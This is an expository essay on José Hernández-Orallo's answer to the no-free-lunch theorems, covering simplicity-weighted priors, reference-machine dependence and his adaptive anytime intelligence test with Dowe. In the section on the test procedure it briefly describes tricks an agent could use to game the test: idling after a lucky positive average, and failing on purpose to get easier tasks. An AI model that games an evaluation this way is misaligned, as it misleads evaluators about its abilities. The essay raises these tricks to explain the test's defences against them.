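# Hernández-Orallo on no-free-lunch theorems and universal intelligence tests

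## What the no-free-lunch theorems say and what they assume

The no-free-lunch theorems are about problem-solving methods, such as procedures that learn from examples or search for the best of many options. Each theorem states that all methods perform equally well on average over a certain set of problems, when those problems are weighted in an even-handed way. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known versions in the 1990s. Some readers have reasoned that if no method beats any other on average, then no system can be intelligent in general, and a test of general intelligence has nothing to measure.

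José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, accepts the theorems but rejects that conclusion. In his book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) and related papers, he objects to how tasks are counted. The counting also matters in practice, because he and David Dowe designed an intelligence test for agents of any kind, and anyone building such a test must decide which tasks to include and how often each comes up.

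An agent here is the system under test. Only its policy matters, meaning how it chooses each action given what it has seen so far. After each action, the task, or environment, returns an observation and a numerical reward that scores how the agent is doing. The agent's result on the task is its expected total reward, usually with early and late steps weighted differently. Guessing a label is a task of this kind, where the action is naming the label and a correct guess gets a reward of 1. Searching for the highest value of a function is another.

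Kolmogorov complexity, written K, measures how simple an object is. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on a chosen universal computer or programming language, called the reference machine. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the standard illustration: a string of a million ones has a very short description, while a record of a million coin tosses probably needs about a million bits. Changing the reference machine changes these lengths by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. Simple objects are rare because there are few short programs. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string, so giving all problems equal weight puts most of the weight on noise.

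### Predicting labels

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, studied supervised learning, in which an algorithm receives a training set of labeled inputs and must then label other inputs. He counted errors only on inputs outside the training set, so an algorithm gets no credit for memorizing. For any two algorithms A and B, there are, loosely speaking, "as many" true labelings on which A has the lower expected error as there are on which B does, provided errors are scored in a standard way, such as one point per wrong label. The result also applies to cross-validation, in which a researcher tries several algorithms on held-back data and keeps the one with the fewest errors. By Wolpert's count, keeping the one with the *most* errors works just as well.

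Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the averaging behind this. Inputs may occur with any frequencies, but every way of assigning labels to them gets equal weight. (Wolpert allows random labels, so strictly he spreads the weight evenly over label probabilities.) With two possible labels, every algorithm then has an expected error of exactly 1/2.

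An example with three points shows how much depends on the weights. Each point is labeled 0 or 1, so there are eight possible labelings. A learner sees the labels of the first two points and predicts the label of the third. Under the repeating rule, it predicts the same label as the second point, and under the reversing rule, it predicts the opposite label.

| Labels | Which rule is right | Equal weights | Constant labelings heavy | Alternating labelings heavy |
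|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | repeating | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 001 | reversing | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| 010 | reversing | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 011 | repeating | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| 100 | repeating | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| 101 | reversing | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 110 | reversing | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| 111 | repeating | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Chance that repeating is right | | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

With equal weights, each rule is right in 4 of the 8 cases. If 000 and 111 each get a quarter of the weight, the repeating rule is right two thirds of the time and the reversing rule one third. If 010 and 101 get those weights instead, the figures swap, even though the rules are the same.

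Cleverer rules do not help when every sequence has equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald work through the case where the learner starts without having seen any labels and must predict all three in turn. Each of the 128 possible methods makes no mistakes on one of the eight sequences, one mistake on three, two mistakes on three, and three mistakes on one.

If every labeling is equally likely, the labels already seen carry no information about those still hidden, so there is nothing to learn. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, someone who weights all histories of the sky's colour equally must hold, after a thousand years of blue, that green is as likely as blue tomorrow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that critics of Wolpert have described this equal weighting as the definition of a universe in which learning is impossible. It is not very alarming that every learner does equally badly in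 such a universe.

### Searching, and block uniformity

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, turned to search. There is a finite set X of points and a finite set Y of possible values, and an unknown function f gives each point its value. A search algorithm evaluates one point after another, never the same point twice, and chooses each new point in the light of the values found so far. Write $d_m^y$ for the list of values it has found after m evaluations. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

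$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum runs over every function from X to Y, each counted once. One can check this by counting. For a deterministic algorithm, a given list of m values fixes which points it visited and what it found there, and leaves the other points free, so exactly $|Y|^{|X|-m}$ functions produce that list. The number does not depend on the algorithm. It follows that any score computed from the values found has the same average for all algorithms. If the goal is a high value, an algorithm that always climbs does no better than one that always descends. Running time lies outside the result, since the score may depend only on the values.

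The theorem holds under equal weights but doesn't require them. Wolpert and Macready already pointed to some uneven weightings under which it still holds, and Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, treated uneven weightings in general. The exact condition is called block uniformity, and Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, state it most clearly. Two functions belong to the same block if they take each value at the same number of points. A weighting is block uniform if all functions within a block have equal weight, though the weight may differ between blocks. All search algorithms perform equally on every possible score if and only if the weighting is block uniform.

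In the table, 000 and 111 each form their own block, the labelings with a single 1 form a third, and those with two 1s form a fourth. When the constant labelings are heavy, every labeling in the two larger blocks still weighs 1/12, so the weighting is block uniform. It breaks the tie between the two prediction rules but leaves all search algorithms tied. For example, if the task is to find a point labelled 1 in two looks, the chance of success is 2/3 whichever two points one examines. When the alternating labelings are heavy, the weighting is not block uniform, because 010 outweighs 001 and 100. Looking at the first two points then succeeds with probability 5/6, while looking at the two end points succeeds with probability 2/3.

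Someone who knows that labels tend to agree can use that fact to predict a hidden label. But the fact applies equally to every hidden point, so it gives a searcher no reason to look in one place before another. To dismiss a no-free-lunch theorem, one therefore has to say which theorem is meant and how the distribution of real problems differs from a uniform one, not just that it differs.

When all functions in a chosen set are weighted equally, the search theorem holds exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the points of any function in the set gives a function that is also in the set. Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that such sets are a negligible share of all possible sets, and that problem classes of practical relevance are unlikely to be among them. The second point is more persuasive because the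 first counts all sets equally, which resembles the disputed assumption that all functions are equally likely.

### What Wolpert claims for the even count

Wolpert and Macready wrote in 1997 that the problems a practitioner faces will certainly not have a uniform distribution, and Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, repeats that nobody should read the theorems as advocating one. He uses the even count as a tool to show that an algorithm's performance is an inner product, the sum over all problems of how well it does on each one times that problem's weight. In the three-point example, the repeating rule's scores are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, and multiplying them by the entries in any weights column of the table and adding the results gives the figure at the foot of that column. An algorithm can do well overall only by doing well on the problems that carry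 more weight.

Knowing only that the true weighting is uneven does not justify preferring any particular algorithm. Wolpert shows that if one averages evenly over all possible weightings, all search algorithms again come out equal. To justify a method, one therefore has to specify what structure in the world favours it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald are not persuaded by the move to a higher level. They seem right, because anyone who asked why all labelings should count equally can also ask why all weightings should. They say Wolpert must justify his assumption, and they doubt that it makes sense to speak of an objective probability distribution over learning situations. They think a weaker claim holds without any weighting, namely that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well.

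Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls results of this weaker kind absolute, to distinguish them from results that are relative to a measure. He proves a series of them for learners that try to predict an endless sequence of bits. For some of these problems, every method has a rival that succeeds in all the same cases and more, so no method is best. This limits generality whatever weights are chosen, but it does not imply that all agents tie, which would make a test useless. A test can still rank agents when none of them is perfect.

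### From algorithms to agents

The tie carries over to intelligence tests under the right assumptions. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed defining an agent's intelligence as its average result over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighing more. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) replaced their environments with finite-state machines, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. He gave equal weight to all machines with the same number of states and left the weights of the different sizes open. He also required that no machine ever return to a state it has left, and that each run long enough for the agent to finish its allotted steps.

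Under these conditions, every agent scores exactly the average of the possible rewards (his Proposition 2). If the rewards are 0 and 1, the most capable agent imaginable and an agent that acts at random both score 1/2.

For each state s and action a, the proof pairs every machine that gives a reward of 0 for taking a in s with an otherwise identical machine that gives a reward of 1. Neither machine can be in s more than once, so by the time the agent reaches s, it has received the same observations and rewards in both. It is therefore equally likely in both machines to reach s and take a at any given step, and the reward for doing so averages 1/2 across the pair. The agent may behave differently after receiving a 1 instead of a 0, but the same argument applies to each later reward. Summing over all states and actions gives an expected reward of 1/2 at every step.

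This result depends heavily on the ban on returning to a state. Without it, agents can differ in expected reward even when every machine counts equally. For example, a machine might have one state and two buttons, each with a fixed reward of 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. An agent that repeats a button after a 1 and switches after a 0 has an expected reward of 1/2 on its first press and 3/4 on its second. An agent that presses the same button regardless has an expected reward of 1/2 both times.

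Hibbard admits that the condition may look artificial and defends it by arguing that, under the second law of thermodynamics, the universe as a whole never repeats a state. He adds, however, that people learn by recognising that a new situation resembles an old one. Under his equal weighting of environments, such resemblances are no help, because an environment's past behaviour gives no information about its future. He concludes that a useful measure of intelligence has to weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

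### The step to impossibility

Others have concluded from the no-free-lunch theorems that a general-purpose system, or even the concept of general intelligence, is impossible. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*, cites a 2009 work by Edmonds for this conclusion and responds to it. The argument treats every possible output of a problem as equally likely, in which case the theorems apply and no method is better than any other on average. One can instead regard problems as programs and weight them by a universal distribution, which favours simple ones. He traces this approach to the theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Hernández-Orallo's own proposal, policy-general intelligence, spreads the weight evenly over the solutions at each level of task difficulty and then aggregates over a range of difficulties. He argues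 that some agents can then be better than others in general.

His summary equates "every output equally likely" with block uniformity, which is a weaker condition. As the constant labelings showed, block uniformity guarantees a tie among searchers but not among predictors. The slip doesn't undermine his argument, but a reader who took it literally would think the prediction theorem holds under weaker assumptions than it does.

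*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a more careful version of the inference. It argues that because all learners perform equally well under the uniform average, general learning can only be defined relative to a distribution over tasks, so anyone who claims generality has assumed such a distribution, explicitly or implicitly. Hernández-Orallo could accept nearly all of this, but he disagrees about which distribution to assume.

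The inference reached a wider public in December 2025, in an exchange that The Decoder covered in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. He said the no-free-lunch theorem implies that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but that brains and AI foundation models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

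LeCun and three co-authors took up the reply two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They answer that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also invoke the no-free-lunch theorem against any definition of general intelligence that covers everything computable, and add that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. They present this as the same point in other words, but it is a different one, because the theorems assume no limit on energy and would hold for a learner with unlimited resources.

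Hassabis's restriction to computable problems also leaves the tie in place. Every function on a finite set is computable, so the theorems of Wolpert and Macready already concern only computable problems. His point about enough data is stronger. A system that can eventually learn any finite table, given every entry, is general in a legitimate sense. Wolpert's theorem does not contradict this, because the theorem concerns only the entries the system has not yet seen.

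## Weighting tasks by their simplicity, and what that choice settles

Hernández-Orallo replied to the impossibility argument in 2019 by treating problems as programs rather than as equally likely outputs. Programs can't all be weighted equally because there are infinitely many of them. Equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero. Hernández-Orallo concludes that "any universal distribution can be assumed instead", and that one can then define agents that are general in theory, though at best weakly optimal.

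The impossibility of weighting infinitely many tasks equally settles less than it seems to. The no-free-lunch theorems concern finite sets of problems, which one can weight equally. Hibbard notes that when infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, the weight must approach zero as complexity grows. This forces some preference for simplicity in the long run, but it leaves open how fast the weight falls and which of the simpler environments weigh most.

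A universal distribution settles both questions by giving an object x the weight $2^{-K(x)}$, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The reference machine must use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight at or below 1. Up to a constant factor, the weight of x is the probability that the machine would produce x if coin tosses determined its program. Everitt and colleagues use this fact to defend the distribution, arguing that if some unknown program generated the problem, it is more natural to be even-handed about programs than about outputs. The distribution is also universal in the technical sense that, for any computable distribution, there is a positive constant c such that the universal distribution gives every object at least c times the weight the computable one gives it.

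In Legg and Hutter's measure, which applies this weighting to environments, the intelligence of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi,$$

where μ runs over all computable environments and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in μ, kept between 0 and 1. The top score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI starts from the same weights, updates them as observations arrive, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly.

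### How much an agent can gain from simplicity

Lattimore and Hutter prove that when tasks are weighted by simplicity, algorithms for predicting labels no longer all perform equally well on average. There are two possible labels, and the learner sees the labels of all but a fixed number of points. If there are enough points in total, some algorithm has an expected error below 1/2. When every label it has seen is a 1, this algorithm predicts 1 for the rest. A short program can print 1s forever, whereas a program that breaks the pattern near the end must also encode where to break it, so the unbroken pattern gets more weight. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", since it guarantees only some advantage over guessing.

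Their second, stronger result concerns a classifier that picks the simplest labeling consistent with the training data. If the classifier sees a small share θ of the labels on n points, and the true labeling has complexity K, its error is at most about 2K/(nθ). For a labeling of 500 bits over a million points, with a tenth of the labels shown, the bound is roughly 1%, before adding constants that could double it. No program can implement this classifier exactly, because the complexity of a labeling is not computable.

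The result also requires well-chosen training points. In one of their examples, each of the sixteen four-bit strings is labelled with its first bit. A learner trained only on the first eight strings, 0000 to 0111, sees only the label 0. The simplest guess is then that every label is 0, which is wrong for the other eight strings. Picking the training points by coin toss would very probably avoid this.

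Searchers gain less from weighting tasks by simplicity. Everitt and colleagues consider functions that are 1 at a single point, the "needle", and 0 everywhere else. These functions form one block, so the search theorem holds only if they have equal weight. But a program that puts the needle at the first point has the same length however large the space is, while a typical position in a space of a million points takes about 20 bits to specify. In a large enough space the weights therefore differ, and some searchers do better than others.

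The same needle functions limit how much better than random search an algorithm can do. Finding a 0 reveals almost nothing about where the needle is, so if all positions are equally likely, a searcher must look at about half the points on average. Needle functions are also simple enough that their share of the weight under the universal distribution does not vanish as the space grows. The expected number of looks needed to find a maximum therefore grows in proportion to the size of the space for any search algorithm, computable or not, and none can beat random search by more than a constant factor.

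A second proof, for computable algorithms, doesn't use needles. A short program can simulate the algorithm on every possible function and output one on which it finds the maximum last. The program's length depends on the algorithm and not on the size of the space, so the worst case always keeps some weight. That weight may be tiny, on the order of $2^{-100}$ for an algorithm that takes 100 bits to describe, and the authors warn against reading too much into the bound. Searchers may still differ a great deal in practice. But the needle functions show that a task can be simple to describe and hard to solve, which is a problem for any test that assumes simple tasks are easy.

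### Whether real problems are simple

These theorems assume that simple problems come up more often. This is partly an empirical question, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked at both data and models. They compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the program needed to unpack it. After they shuffled the data, the same method compressed it only to 837 megabytes, so much of the saving came from order in the data. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 gigabytes before shuffling and 9.69 after. Data chosen uniformly at random would almost never compress like this.

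Compressible inputs do not guarantee predictable labels, so the authors also used trained neural networks to compress the labels of tables and images. On most of the tables, the compressed labels were far shorter than a plain list, even counting the bits that describe the network. They then trained networks designed for images on tabular data, such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, by turning each column into a pixel. The networks still predicted well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated.

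To test language models, the researchers generated number sequences from short formulas. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 models assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, much as in a universal distribution. The larger models had a stronger bias toward simple sequences.

One experiment compared GPT-2 models before and after training. The models wrote sequences of 100 binary symbols, and the complexity of each sequence was measured as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Sequences of coin tosses averaged 98.36. Untrained models averaged about 98.0, which is only slightly lower, but the difference was too consistent to be chance. Trained models averaged between 46 and 61, and the largest model had the lowest average. Nearly all of the preference for simple sequences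 in this experiment therefore came from training on human text, and little came from the design of the network.

This is good evidence that many problems people care about share structure that one general method can use, but weaker evidence for weighting all tasks by $2^{-K}$. People tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern, and the authors say they cannot be sure that their findings hold for all datasets. Compression also gives only an upper limit on complexity, and many distributions other than the universal one make compressible data more likely.

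### Most of the weight falls on a few tasks

A test that follows the Legg-Hutter weights closely would consist mostly of trivial tasks. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) start from Legg and Hutter's definition in *Measuring universal intelligence* and estimate that environments of complexity 4 or less would hold about 95% of the weight. This is a rough illustration, and the exact figure depends on the machine. For instance, if a machine had one environment at each complexity from 1 to 4, those four would hold 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or about 94%. Drawing tasks at random by these weights would repeatedly produce the same few, and removing the repeats would leave little more than a list of environments in order of complexity.

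Hernández-Orallo and Dowe doubt that the resulting score would match what people mean by intelligence. They are not sure that an agent that solves everything below 20 bits and nothing above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well everywhere. They add that a genius who was bad at simple things would score badly.

Even the remaining 5% is easier than its complexity suggests. In one of their examples, an environment has two actions and behaves simply unless the agent performs one particular sequence of n actions, which opens up a complicated part. The environment's complexity is high because its program must describe that part. An agent acting at random would reach it with probability $1/2^n$ and would otherwise see only the simple part.

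Hibbard observes that, for any reference machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score. Choosing a different machine can increase that number, but it can also change which environments those are.

### The reference machine can decide the ranking

Legg and Hutter argued that one can just pick a reference machine, since changing it alters K by at most a constant, but they cautioned that the choice could affect how agents compare. Hibbard showed how large this effect can be in his Proposition 1. For any environment μ, there is a reference machine on which an agent's intelligence is half its reward in μ, plus an arbitrarily small amount.

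The construction starts from an ordinary machine and changes how it reads programs. For example:

- The program "1" runs μ.
- A program that starts with between one and ten 0s, followed by a 1, never halts.
- A program that starts with eleven 0s runs whatever comes next on the original machine.

The new machine can still run everything the old one could, so it is universal. But μ now has half the weight, and all other environments together have at most $2^{-11}$, or 1/2048. Suppose μ rewards the agent for pressing the left button. An agent that only presses left gets the full reward of 1 in μ and scores at least 0.5. An agent that tries the other buttons first, and so gets only 0.9 in μ, scores below 0.451, even if it gets the full reward in every other environment.

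Complexities on the new machine are at most 11 bits higher than on the old one. That hardly matters for an object with a complexity of a million bits, but a difference of 11 bits changes an object's weight by a factor of 2,048. *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) likewise points out that the constant matters little when K is large, but that most of the probability lies where K is small.

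Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give a universal distribution under which all agents tie if they care only about their first m steps. This result bears directly on Hernández-Orallo's 2019 reply. If there are two possible actions, every program on their machine begins with m extra bits, one for each step. When the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment. All patterns of m bits have equal weight, so on average the environment receives the same mix of actions whatever the agent does, and every agent has the same expected reward.

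Replacing a uniform distribution with "any" universal one is therefore not enough to break the tie. The machine is contrived, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the proof fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same. Everitt and colleagues' result has a similar limit, because the size at which searchers begin to differ depends on the machine. A real test has a fixed length, so its designer has to choose a machine on which agents differ.

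Other machines in the paper produce differences, but absurd ones. One uses an environment designed to give a reward of 0 forever after AIXI's first action and 1 forever after any other. A universal distribution can put 99.9% of its weight on this environment. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. The paper also shows that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some universal distribution brings the policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

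That last result uses what they call a dogmatic prior. It puts much of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a given policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. An AIXI that starts from this prior follows the policy as long as it expects a reasonable reward from doing so. Because it never departs from the policy, everything it sees is consistent with that environment, and it never finds out that departing would not end its rewards.

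A predictor of a computable sequence of bits would recover from a bad choice of machine. Changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors, because the predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed. An agent may not recover, because it sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, and its early mistakes may be irreversible. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of machine.

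Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for a stable distribution over machines based on how short a program each needs to simulate the others, and proved that none exists. If we require a short translation to and from some standard machine, we still have to choose the standard. A short translation in one direction offers little protection, because a machine with a dogmatic prior may need only about ten extra bits to run the original machine's programs.

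Hibbard's remedy was to write environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and to set a minimum and a maximum program length. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that it is unclear how to choose the minimum, that a test needs simple environments to measure weak agents at all, and that larger environments usually take longer to test.

In 2015, Hernández-Orallo called the choice of $2^{-K}$ a "metadefinition" that can yield virtually any performance measure, depending on the machine, because a universal distribution can approximate any computable distribution arbitrarily closely. This is a serious concession, since he relies on universal distributions to answer the no-free-lunch argument. The proofs behind it show that weighting tasks by simplicity does not by itself define a test. However, they use machines designed to produce this problem, and they do not show that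 using two common programming languages would lead to very different rankings of agents.

### Whether simplicity answers Wolpert

Wolpert replied to Lattimore and Hutter in 2020 that their work "simply makes an assumption for a particular prior" and then finds that some algorithms do better under it, which is consistent with his theorems. He is right about the logic, and Lattimore and Hutter hardly disagree, since they write that assuming simplicity is still a bias, though one that favours no particular kind of structure. They reject the further claim that no bias could serve for all interesting problems and that algorithms must therefore be specialised.

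The universal distribution assumes that the world favours simple problems, so it cannot explain why the world should. The argument from programs gives equal weight to programs instead of outputs, which leaves open why programs should be weighted equally and in which language they should be written. Evidence such as Goldblum and colleagues' does not settle the matter either. If all problems count equally, as in Wolpert's analysis, a method that has beaten its rival on most past problems is no more likely to beat it on the next ones. Using the past success of simple explanations to justify simplicity therefore assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

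This is David Hume's problem of induction, and building a test of intelligence does not require solving it. Wolpert remarks that nobody disputes the assumption behind judging methods on held-back data, though nobody has managed to state it mathematically. He also cites his earlier work, in which a form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, follows from the weaker assumption that an algorithm does better on average as it receives more data. Anyone who builds a test to predict how agents will do in this world already accepts some such assumption. For that purpose, it is enough that the tie depends on weights there is no good reason to adopt.

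A preference for simple explanations does not justify a test of simple tasks. Hibbard points out that Occam's razor applies to answers, whereas the programs in the Legg-Hutter measure are questions, and longer programs are harder questions that should arguably get more weight. He allows that one might still favour short programs because they are more likely to occur. That is a reason to expect simple tasks in the world, but an examiner who wants to tell able agents apart may have good reason to set harder ones.

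## The anytime intelligence test of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe

The right difficulty for a test depends on the agent taking it. In a 2010 paper, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose finding that difficulty during the test. The examiner starts with the simplest environments, moves to more complex ones when the agent does well, and moves back to simpler ones when it does badly.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call the test universal because they want it to work for any biological or artificial system, present or future, at any level of intelligence and any speed. The word has a different sense in "universal distribution". "Anytime" means the examiner can stop the test at any moment and still have a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test has run.

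Psychologists already use computerized tests that adapt to the person. These typically start at medium difficulty and estimate each question's difficulty from earlier test-takers' results. Neither practice suits an examinee that might be a child, an ape or an unfamiliar program, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe start at the lowest difficulty and calculate each task's complexity from its definition.

### Which environments qualify

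Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, because there is no sure way to tell whether a short program that is still running will eventually produce the object. Leonid Levin's variant, Kt, adds a charge for running time:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\,\{\, l(p) + \log \mathrm{time}(p, x) \,\},$$

where p runs over the programs that produce x, l(p) is the length of p in bits, and time(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. With logarithms to base 2, a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps costs 30, and every doubling of the time adds 1. The charge makes the search finite. Once someone has found a program that costs 30, any cheaper one must finish within a known number of steps, so one can run each candidate that long and then give up on it.

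An environment keeps responding for as long as the agent acts, so its total running time has no limit. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe charge for its slowest single response instead:

$$Kt^{max}(\mu, n) = \min_{p}\,\{\, l(p) + \log \max_{i \le n} \Delta\mathrm{time}(p, a_{1:i}) \,\}.$$

Here p runs over the programs for the environment μ, and Δtime is how long the program takes to return the next reward and observation after the actions $a_{1:i}$. The maximum covers every sequence of up to n actions. Without the limit n, some environments would have infinite complexity. One example in the paper is an environment whose i-th response depends on whether i is prime, which takes longer to check as i grows. The time term also moves slow environments toward the later stages of the test, but only slightly. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, a response that takes an hour adds about 42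 to the complexity.

Many environments, including some of the simplest, reveal nothing about the agent, such as one that always gives the same reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require environments to be reward-sensitive. Whatever the agent has done so far, it must have at least two ways to continue that lead to different total rewards within a set number of actions. The agent can still make irreversible mistakes, such as going through a door and never getting back, as long as its actions on the other side still affect its rewards. Draughts does not qualify, because a player can reach a position in which every move loses. It would qualify if a loss after 45 moves scored better than a loss after 25.

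Reward sensitivity also rules out the environment that Leike and Hutter use for their dogmatic prior, where the agent gets no more rewards once it departs from a certain policy. It doesn't rule out very similar environments, since rewards that differ by a millionth would satisfy the definition. A footnote in the paper suggests setting a minimum difference.

The last requirement is balance. Rewards in a balanced environment range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random has an expected reward of 0. If all rewards were positive, a fast agent could build up a high total just by acting often. The paper's Example 4 shows how balance works. A robot faces three cells, each with its own button. One cell holds a white ball, another holds a black ball, and the third is empty. Pressing the button for the white ball's cell earns 1, the black ball's cell costs 1, and the empty cell earns 0. At each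 step, the environment picks one of four arrangements with equal probability:

| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | white | black | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| empty | black | white | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| white | empty | black | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| white | black | empty | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average reward | | | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

A robot that always presses the same button earns 1/2, −1/4 or −1/4 on average, depending on the button. A robot that presses at random earns the average of the three, which is 0. Balance requires only that the random robot average 0. A robot that looks for the white ball and presses its button earns 1 every time, and one that presses the black ball's button earns −1.

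Agents can earn different rewards in a single balanced environment and still have the same expected reward over a set of such environments. Suppose each environment has two buttons and a fixed list that determines which button gives a reward of 1 at each step, while the other gives −1. Every such environment is balanced and reward-sensitive. But if all lists of a given length have equal weight, the no-free-lunch argument applies again, and every agent has an expected reward of 0. The restrictions remove useless environments, but agents' expected rewards can differ over this set only if the lists have unequal weights.

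### The procedure step by step

The full test, Definition 18 in the paper, keeps track of a complexity level ξ and a time slot τ:

1. Set ξ to 1 and τ to one microsecond.
2. Choose a balanced, reward-sensitive environment that the agent has not met before, with a complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ. If none is left, raise ξ by 1 and look again.
3. Let the agent act until the slot runs out, and record its average reward.
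4. Change ξ by ξ × reward / 2.
5. Lengthen τ by half.
6. Go back to step 2, unless time is up. The score is the mean of the recorded rewards.

An agent that receives a reward of 0.5 at complexity 4 moves up by 4 × 0.5 / 2 = 1, to complexity 5. If its next reward is −0.4, it moves back to complexity 4. The time slot grows whatever the agent does. It first exceeds one second after 35 increases, and the 35 environments before that take less than three seconds in total.

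An agent could cheat by acting at random until its average reward happened to be positive and then doing nothing for the rest of the slot. To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe leave out the most recent rewards in proportion to the idle time at the end. If an agent acts ten times in the first half of a slot and then stops, only its first five rewards count.

The other trick is to fail on purpose to get easier tasks. If any negative reward lowered the complexity as much as a high reward had raised it, an agent could alternate between earning nearly 1 and earning −0.01, averaging about 0.5 while staying at the simplest levels. Under the actual rule, an agent that earns 1 at complexity 4 moves up to 6 and must earn −2/3 to get back to 4, so it averages 1/6 over that cycle. The rule thus reduces the gain from deliberate failure but doesn't eliminate it. Easy environments also run out, because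 the test never repeats one.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe leave the complexity an agent reaches out of its score and offer it only as extra information about how the test went. This is risky in an adaptive test. If every agent's rewards fell to 0 once the environments became hard enough, each agent would hover around its own limit, and a strong agent and a weak one could finish with similar averages. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect this not to happen, because complex environments usually contain simple parts. An agent slightly better than random should then keep earning slightly more than 0 however complex the environments become. This is a hypothesis, and they say in their slides on the paper that someone still has to show, by theory or experiment, that the score converges.

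Speed also strongly affects the score. A person who needs four seconds per action cannot act in the first 38 environments and scores 0 in each. A 20-minute test has time for 49 environments, so even with a perfect reward in the other 11, the person would score only about 0.22. The paper points out that speed matters less in longer tests, but the effect fades very slowly because each slot is 50% longer than the one before. The person would need about a year and a half of testing to be able to act in half of the environments.

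An examiner who knows something about the agent can start with a longer time slot, but agents with different starting slots are no longer taking the same test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's other remedy is a version that limits the number of actions instead of the time. They recommend giving an unknown agent both versions. An agent that does badly on the timed version and well on the other is slow but intelligent.

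### What the design does about the tie

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe do not discuss the no-free-lunch theorems in this paper. The phrase "no free lunch" appears only in the reference list, in the title of the journal version of Hibbard's proof, *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011). They cite that article for his proposal to leave out the simplest environments. Their test design is still relevant to the theorems because it determines which tasks count and how much.

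The test draws its tasks from a non-uniform source, starting with environments that have short, fast programs. The exact weights matter less than in the Legg-Hutter measure, where a few of the simplest environments would dominate the score. At each stage, the examiner chooses among environments whose complexities differ by at most 1, so their weights under $2^{-Kt^{max}}$ differ by at most a factor of two. The complexity of the next environment then depends on the agent's results. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that this makes the test "less dependent on the chosen distribution".

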